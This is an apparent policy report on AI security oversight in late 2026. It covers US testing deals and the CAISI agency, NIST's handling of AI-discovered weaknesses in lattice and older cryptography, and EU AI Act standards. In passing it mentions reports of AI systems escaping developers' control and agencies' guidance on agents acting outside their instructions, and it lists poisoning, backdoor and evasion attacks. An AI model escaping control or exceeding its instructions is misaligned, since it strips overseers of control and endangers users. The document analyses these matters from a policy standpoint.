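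Section 3(c) of the order, however, says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The White House repeated this denial in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In July, a White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases.

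The denial of licensing is accurate, but it covers only what Section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department got much the same result through export law. The president also gave up little by disclaiming licensing because, according to Just Security, he couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without support from an existing statute.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened in June and July, but two cases in a month don't prove a lasting system exists. A real licensing system would normally have published criteria, an application procedure and a right of appeal. Developers currently have the disadvantages of a licence without those protections.

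The administration hasn't published the voluntary framework, so it is hard to know whether the practice continued. The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Information reported in early November that it was still refusing to release information about the framework. Conner lists unanswered questions about which models the framework covers, who can see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could affect Britain, where AISI has been testing American models.

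*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view of the order. It argues that the order's most useful part is a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress would need such a test for any future law, and agencies could start building it before a law is passed. This is a good argument for the testing, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure around it secret.

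### How companies help to write the guidance

Companies can influence US guidance in several ways besides NIST's public consultations, including through a NIST consortium that began in 2024 with about 200 partners. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name, making it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National reports that it now concentrates on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Members who build models can therefore help decide how to measure them. These members often know best which measurements make sense, but they also have an interest in tests that their products pass.

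In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what companies can voluntarily tell the government about attacks on AI systems and what CISA will do with the information. CISA developed it with companies and foreign agencies after two exercises that rehearsed the response to an AI incident. Companies that share information can get warnings based on what others have reported. A 2015 law also protects them from some lawsuits over such sharing. Congress let that law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, and cautious lawyers might well have advised companies not to share anything until it was restored.

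Some companies write the tests themselves. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published DualChem, a benchmark made through a partnership with CAISI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership gives CAISI a test that it might not have had the staff to write, and Scale AI can use its government partner's name when selling testing to others.

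The industry accord of September 2026 is the loosest arrangement. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed it on 29 September, the day of a White House summit on AI. The president had asked for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. ABC News found that the administration hadn't said how it would check whether companies kept their promises.

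| Channel | What companies give | What they get | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Early access to models, sometimes without safeguards | Expert testing, and goodwill in Washington | Knowledge of new abilities before attackers have them |
| NIST consortium | Staff time and technical advice | A say in how NIST measures AI | Expertise that it would struggle to hire |
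| CISA's playbook | Reports of attacks and flaws | Warnings and help with incidents | A view across many companies |
| September accord | A promise to police themselves | Probably a better chance of avoiding binding rules | A public commitment, with no announced way to check it |

The agencies also advise developers. In October 2026, for example, NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly issued voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

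### Too few people to be independent

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. It has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. The head of NIST then became acting director while still running the rest of the institute.

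Losing staff is a problem for CISA, which shrank by nearly a quarter in the first five months of 2025, from roughly 3,300 employees to 2,540. The second figure comes from the Department of Homeland Security's plan for that autumn's government shutdown and is now old. The June order has since given CISA more work, with new directives to write, a share in the clearinghouse and more local organisations to support. The order also directed the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cyber security specialists, which may fill some of the gap.

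A staff shortage makes company influence more likely, even if nobody intends it. A tester with few engineers has to rely on developers to explain their models, on partners to write benchmarks and on companies to report what they have fixed. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that wanted a weak tester wouldn't ask for that, though it might prefer one federal tester it knows well to several unfamiliar state regulators.

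Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters told ABC News that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials might soften the centre's findings to please the president or the industry. They don't point to a case where this has happened, but testers who report to the president's advisers would find it harder to publish embarrassing results.

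CAISI already publishes less than it did. Officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The centre still publishes some research, although ABC News writes that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft on evaluation methods that is open for comment until February 2027. If the pause mainly affects reports on American models, as this pattern suggests, American buyers can learn more from their government about flaws in Chinese AI than about flaws in the products they are most likely to use.

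### What secrecy protects

The case for close contact with companies is strong. Without it, CAISI would have only an ordinary customer's access to the best American models and would learn of dangerous new abilities when everyone else did. Some secrecy is necessary because companies won't share unreleased models or disclose unfixed flaws if they expect the information to become public. Publishing the private test questions would also make them useless, because developers could train their models on them.

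These reasons don't justify hiding the rules. Attackers would gain little from knowing how a developer asks for a review, how long the government has to answer or how it chooses trusted partners, but that information would be valuable to companies and the public, who could see whether the government treats competitors alike. A developer that knew the precise threshold might keep a model's score just below it, but the government could keep the threshold classified and still publish the procedure. Many of the developers' own engineers can't learn the details now, since most have no security clearance.

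Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. The same understaffed agencies would have to protect those systems.

Conner wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to write it into law as a temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto. Under such a law, the government could still have stopped Anthropic's models on 12 June, but it would have had to give its reasons, and Anthropic could have challenged them in court.

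## How NIST responded to AI discoveries in cryptography

In the second half of 2026, AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic published its findings about the newest encryption standards, and outside experts assessed those findings within two weeks. AI companies also told the US government about weaknesses in older encryption that is still in use, and the details remain secret. NIST writes the civilian US standards for cryptography, so organisations looked to it for guidance on what was still safe.

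### Lattices and the new standards

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though strangers may be listening. For decades they did this with RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. A large enough quantum computer could reverse them. Nobody has built one yet, but a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Post-quantum cryptography methods run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum ones.

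NIST (2024) published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, after an eight-year effort. Two of them rely on lattices: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Such signatures can show, for example, that a software update came from its maker. The third standard, SLH-DSA, also produces signatures but relies on hashes.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. On a sheet of graph paper, anyone can see which point is nearest to a pencil mark, but in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, no known method finds it in a reasonable time. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a related problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees a long list of equations containing secret numbers, but each answer is slightly wrong. School algebra would reveal the secret if the answers were exact, but each step makes the errors bigger, until the result is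 useless.

To save space and time, both standards use equations whose coefficients follow a pattern. An ordinary table of 256 by 256 coefficients contains 65,536 separate numbers, but in these "structured" lattices, 256 numbers determine the rest. The pattern might also help an attacker. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, that until November the most practical attacks had essentially ignored it.

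### The attack on HAWK in July

NIST had already lost one candidate standard after an AI model helped find a weakness in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model worked for about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions also lost much of their safety margin but remained impractical to attack.

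The HAWK team withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the team had known about the attack since June, so it had weeks to check the mathematics. The scheme had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Withdrawing it was fairly easy because it wasn't yet a standard. Withdrawing ML-KEM would be harder, because it is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage and protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare.

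### What the main paper proves

On 16 November, Anthropic gave several cryptographers results that an internal research version of Claude had found. Rumours spread over the next two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. On 30 November, the company published four papers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that three of them support the security of lattice-based systems. The fourth contains a new quantum attack on structured lattices.

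The attack takes quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of each patterned block in the lattice and k, the rank, measures how many blocks there are, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the exponent grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. A simplified version, n^(log₂ n), shows what this means. When n goes from 256 to 1,024, it rises from 2^64 to 2^100. An attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^1,024. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

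These simplified figures greatly understate the computation needed to attack ML-KEM, because they leave out poly(k) and the constants, which are enormous. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Older attacks on the two standards need vastly less computation, so an attacker with a quantum computer would have no reason to use the new one, and even the older attacks are far out of reach.

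The attack also gains its advantage as n grows, but both standards keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding blocks, which raises k and makes the attack slower. The theorem does undermine the more general belief that the pattern in structured lattices gives attackers little help. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether any improvement will apply to the standards.

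Claude found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of systems that use unstructured lattices, which are slower but have no pattern to exploit. A failed search is stronger evidence when the model searched harder, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

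### The reviewers and the Lean proofs

Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported CIRG's launch on 29 November, one day before its assessment came out. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly university professors, who serve in a personal capacity. None lists NIST or a national cyber agency as an employer. Some have first-hand knowledge of the standards. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design the schemes behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. He therefore has an interest in those schemes staying in use, but few people without such an interest could have assessed the attack in two weeks.

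Their work was easier because Anthropic also published its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument and catch errors that human readers miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

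*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes how three researchers refuted an even stronger claim about lattices in August. They showed that the proposed algorithm discards too much information to work, so the proof could not be repaired, and anyone who had tried to write it in Lean would have got stuck.

But Lean only checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. If someone had defined the lattices too narrowly, Lean could accept a correct proof about a case that nobody uses. Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers.

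The theorem also doesn't establish how much computation an attack on ML-KEM would take. CIRG's members had to estimate that separately, using AI models to help optimise the attack and calculate the figure. The estimate is so far beyond what any conceivable computer could do that even a very large error in it wouldn't matter today. A better attack could matter, and no proof about this one can rule that out.

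### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch.

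Anthropic had published its papers two days earlier, so many readers assumed the agencies meant those. Britain's NCSC corrected this on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to use it.

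Two days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods, and said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

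Outsiders have tried to guess the rest. The NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several methods that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He may be right, but the NSA hadn't approved any of the listed methods for its most sensitive networks, so the list may partly reflect existing rules. Cloudflare's chief executive, whom the government had briefed, advised people more broadly to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

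| Discovery | Who saw it before the public | Response | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | HAWK's authors, from June | The authors withdrew the scheme within a day | The attack |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices, 30 November | Several cryptographers, from 16 November, and the US government | CIRG published an assessment the same day, and NIST a statement three days later | The papers, the Lean code and CIRG's reasoning |
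| Weaknesses in encryption now in use, announced 2 December | US agencies, the NCSC and at least one other company | The NSA called for a faster switch | Almost nothing |

Organisations need years to replace their encryption, which is a good reason to hide how the secret attacks work. Hiding which algorithms the attacks affect is harder to justify. Naming the algorithms would give attackers a hint about where to look, but Valsorda's post has already given them one. A hospital could also use the names to decide which of its systems to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that organisations without this information may rush their migration, and that rushing makes it cost more and can take important systems offline.

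The next discovery may be even harder for outsiders to assess. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continued. If the NSA adopts those rules, AI companies will find it harder to share their results with the people who design and test encryption, as CIRG asked them to.

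### What NIST said, and what it left out

In a statement posted on the evening of 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to aggressively speed up their move to those standards, starting with their most critical systems. It also wants to reconsider how long today's encryption will last, and Soghoian notes that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring that encryption.

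Ryan had predicted two days earlier that working out what the results meant for the standards would take weeks or months, "not days". NIST answered much sooner but published no calculations, so anyone who wants reasons has to read CIRG's assessment. The US government had seen the results before publication, but NIST hasn't said when its own staff first saw them or whether they did a separate analysis. It is reassuring that NIST and CIRG reached the same conclusion, but NIST's may not be independent evidence.

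Soghoian mainly complains that NIST named no algorithms and expressed confidence only with respect to Anthropic's published research. NIST mentioned the NSA's warning, so it wasn't ignoring the secret discoveries. But an organisation about to spend millions on ML-KEM would want to know whether those discoveries affected the algorithm, and it had to wait until two AI companies answered on 5 December.

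### Two weeks to review, eight years to standardise

CIRG's members assessed the attack in 14 days, while NIST took eight years to produce the standards. The reviewers only had to decide whether one attack breaks particular versions of two schemes. Before adopting a scheme, NIST has to consider every attack that anyone can think of, so it must give rivals years to look for them. The review also relied on the work done during those eight years, because the experts already knew how many computing resources the best older attacks needed.

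Replacing old encryption is also slow. NIST published a draft timetable for the transition in November 2024, and its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still lists it as a draft. On the day the draft came out, the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein wrote on NIST's forum that he had hoped for a "much faster timeline" for ending the use of elliptic curves (Moody, Bernstein and Mattsson (2024), *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*). A faster timeline looks like good advice now, whether or not Valsorda has guessed correctly.

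Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. They have until 2035 for everything else. The NCSC wants British organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. It hasn't changed that date since the secret discovery, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional".

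If the lattice attack became practical, organisations would need an alternative. CIRG wants NIST to prioritise standards that rely on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. NIST has been looking for more signature schemes for years. Regenscheid's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* reports that NIST cut 40 submissions to 14 in October 2024. HAWK's withdrawal leaves one fewer candidate. For key exchange, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, in 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM.

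A new standard only helps if organisations can adopt it. NIST calls the ability to replace an algorithm while keeping systems secure and running "crypto agility". A website can often replace an algorithm with a software update, but a water company with old encryption built into its pump controllers may have to buy new hardware. CIRG recommends designing systems so that organisations can swap individual schemes quickly.

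It also encourages hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Browsers already do this, usually by pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve called X25519. Valsorda suspects that a secret attack breaks some curves, including X25519. If he is right, only ML-KEM now protects much of the web's traffic from anyone who knows the attack.

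## European Union law and the standards it depends on

Most American and British guidance on AI security is voluntary. The European Union has made cyber security a legal duty for the makers of some AI systems, and national authorities will be able to fine those that neglect it. But EU law describes the duty in general terms and leaves the detail to standards. Those standards are late, which is partly why the EU decided in July 2026 to postpone its main AI rules by a year or more.

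### Goals in the law, details in the standards

Since 1985, EU legislators have written much of the bloc's product law by setting a goal, such as that a toy must not choke a small child, and leaving standards bodies to work out how large the parts have to be and how to test them. Engineers can then improve the test without waiting for the European Parliament to amend the law.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but only with the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

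The regulatory model suits toys and lifts, because engineers have decades of accident reports and test results to draw on. The record on AI security is much shorter, and researchers have broken many of the published defences. People who write AI standards therefore often have to agree on good practice when little has been established.

### High-risk systems and the largest models

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, points out that the category also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, though not those that detect financial fraud.

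Under Article 15, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their lives. They must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem, all of which could affect a lender's credit-scoring model.

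| Problem named in Article 15 | What it might look like for the lender |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A fraud ring repays hundreds of small loans so that the model learns to trust applicants like its members |
| Model poisoning | A component from a supplier contains a backdoor that approves anyone with a particular job title |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A broker keeps changing minor details on an application until the model approves it |
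| Confidentiality attacks | Someone queries the model to find out whether a neighbour's unpaid loan was in the training data |
| Model flaws | The model gives high scores when one field is blank, and applicants find out |

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 15 doesn't define "appropriate", so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether the lender's model needs protection against, say, a patient fraud ring.

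The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This last duty is mainly about theft, because someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

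The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but there is no harmonised standard for them. Providers can instead use a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in less than a year with nearly 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories have to define which attackers, including insiders, their security measures should stop.

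*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, interprets one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It divides these responsibilities into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them.

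### Products that contain AI

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to computer programs, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must design these products securely and deal with flaws after the sale. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to give a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). A fuller report must follow within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

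A baby monitor that uses AI to recognise crying would have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, although it probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act. Software that a company installs on its own computers to rank job applicants would have to comply with both laws. If the supplier offers the same software only as an online service, the AI Act still applies but the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't.

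Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. A high-risk AI product that meets the Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer still has to work out what that level is, so it needs the AI standard almost as much as it would without Article 12.

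Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI put 17 standards up for approval in August 2026. The first European standard supporting the law came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

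A harmonised standard starts with a request from the European Commission. Commission officials described the procedure for the AI Act in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced the request in 2025 to match the adopted text. The new request covers only high-risk systems.

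JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards organisations appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them or vote.

A finished draft goes to the national organisations for an "enquiry", a consultation and vote like the one on ETSI's standard. They normally vote again on a revised text. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI Act standards could skip the second vote if the draft was approved in the first. Any comments would then wait for the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A country could therefore point out a serious mistake and still see it published, unless enough other countries voted against the draft.

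The Commission then assesses the standard against a checklist. The requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, could not cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". For example, a company could manage the risks to its own business well and still neglect the people its AI system turns down for a loan.

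If the assessment is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption begins only with that citation. Governments and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission can also write "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to.

So far, one standard is known to have completed all these steps for the AI Act. The table compares it with the committee's draft on AI cyber security.

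| Step | Quality management (EN 18286) | AI cyber security (prEN 18282) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | 2023, replaced in 2025 | 2023, replaced in 2025 |
| Enquiry begins | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 |
| Final approval | June 2026 | Not yet announced |
| Publication | July 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet |

### The draft cyber security standard in December 2026

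In December 2026, prEN 18282 still seems to be a draft, and following it gives no presumption of compliance. In *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), Serbia's standards institute (ISS) gives 6 July as the end of the enquiry. The enquiry began more than eight months after the committee's target date of 27 August 2025.

The January forecast isn't a reliable guide. An earlier listing, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), forecast 31 January 2027 for the quality management standard, which came out six months before that date. That standard took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to the citation recorded by Digital Policy Alert, which may be a better basis for an estimate. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the cyber security standard in late April 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk systems have to comply. That leaves companies enough time to update documents, but little time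 to retrain a model if they have to.

The preview of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) shows how the committee turned Article 15 into a procedure. The provider describes how and where the system will work, identifies its vulnerabilities and the likely threats, and decides which risks matter. The provider then chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. The draft has a section for each of the five problems in the table above, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it.

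The committee followed the wording of the law closely, which should help the draft pass the Commission's assessment. But legislators chose that wording before AI agents were common. The draft gives about five pages to the two kinds of poisoning and only about one to threats specific to generative AI. Prompt injection, a major concern for NIST and the Five Eyes agencies, would mostly have to be covered on that page or under more general headings. Providers still have to deal with it, because Article 15's general duty covers any outsider who alters a system's outputs, but the standard may not help them much.

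The committee also admits that good techniques don't exist for every kind of system. If a measure isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This is sensible given how often defences have failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A provider could write a long justification for doing very little, and the regulator would have to recognise that the justification was weak.

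The draft does not cover ordinary cyber security. The lender could follow every clause on data poisoning and still leave the model on a server with a default password, so it would need other standards too.

### Why ETSI's standard doesn't count

ETSI's EN 304 223, the European standard based on the British code, gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, and hasn't cited EN 304 223.

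ETSI's own analysis, TR 104 065, compares the Act's need for standards with ETSI's work and looks for gaps. Cadzow, who chairs the committee behind EN 304 223, summarised the analysis in May 2025. He said ETSI "has not been invited" to answer the request but that its work was still valid for the Act. According to his slides, the specification that became EN 304 223 "maps to most of the requirements" in the Act.

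A partial mapping between two documents leaves gaps, and a match shows only that both deal with the same subject. For example, ETSI's EN 304 223 and Article 15 of the AI Act both cover testing, but a company could satisfy the ETSI provision with tests that a regulator finds too weak for a credit-scoring model.

EN 304 223 might also have had difficulty passing the Commission's assessment. Under the checklist, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company that makes it or the competence of the company's staff. Much of EN 304 223 covers what organisations do, such as keeping inventories and making staff aware of threats. A provider can still use the standard as evidence of good practice, but the provider has to make that argument itself.

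### Late standards and new dates

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by the end of April 2025. Slides published by the Council of the EU attribute the delay partly to the time needed for consensus and partly to the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Wider participation, which critics of the committee want, therefore also made it slower. The boards of CEN and CENELEC responded by freezing unrelated work, among other measures, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

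The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In late 2025 the Commission proposed that they start some time after the standards or other help became available, and no later than 2 December 2027.

Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines first. The change, part of a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That was six days before the old deadline, so companies that had waited did better than those that had paid to be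 ready on time.

Fixed dates are probably the better choice, because with a moving date, companies whose experts sit on the committee could have delayed their own duties by drafting slowly. But the law will apply in December 2027 even if the cyber security standard is not ready. Postponement also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider significantly changes their design.

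Legal force could still justify the wait. A security manager who wants money for testing has a stronger case if the alternative is a fine, and a careless provider can't ignore the law as it could the British code. But nobody has had to comply with Article 15 yet, so there is no evidence that it makes AI systems safer. By December 2027, more than six and a half years will have passed since the Commission proposed the Act. Britain's voluntary route was much quicker, and companies have been able to use the resulting standard since the end of 2025.

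### ENISA and the national agencies

Cyber agencies fill some of the gaps with advice while companies wait. ENISA doesn't write harmonised standards or enforce the AI Act. In a March 2023 report on AI security and standardisation, it concluded that general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, could reduce many of the risks if someone explained how to apply them to AI. It also found that general standards don't cover some needs well, such as tracing where training data came from. prEN 18282 similarly leaves ordinary security to other documents.

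The Cyber Resilience Act has given ENISA a more operational job. Manufacturers report exploited flaws to ENISA and a national response team through a platform that ENISA runs. ENISA, which has no intelligence service of its own, therefore gets information directly from companies.

National agencies have more technical staff and closer contact with the organisations they advise. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its French counterpart, ANSSI, issued joint advice on AI coding assistants in October 2024. One risk they describe is that an assistant may recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for programmers to install it.

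BSI and ANSSI told companies to analyse the risks before introducing AI coding assistants and not to treat them as a substitute for experienced developers. They also said that if programmers produce more code with AI, the teams that check the code have to grow too.

An ordinary coding assistant isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't protect a company from a package the assistant invented. The two agencies' advice isn't binding, but they could agree on it without a vote of 34 countries, and it reached programmers more than three years before the high-risk rules are due to start.

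### Whether large companies control the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21. The group argued that large technology companies dominate the committee, and that the public can't see whom the experts work for or read the minutes. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) covered the inquiry that followed.

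The secrecy matters because harmonised standards have legal effects. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that they form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The European Commission replied that this interest applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, because drafts have no legal effect. That may be right in law, but it would mean people had no right to read a standard until it was too late to change it.

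Outsiders can't easily check who dominates the committee. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are behind a login, and "independents" could include consultants whose clients nobody has to name. Counting the experts also doesn't show who wrote the text. An engineer employed to draft standards full-time will usually have more influence than an academic who reads the drafts at weekends.

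One safeguard is EU funding for four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. The small firms' organisation leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard, and ANEC, the consumers' organisation, helped with that standard from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Another safeguard is that anyone can comment during an enquiry, and CEN (2026) reports that 31 of its national members take comments online. For the cyber security draft, several Nordic standards organisations held a public webinar two weeks before the enquiry closed.

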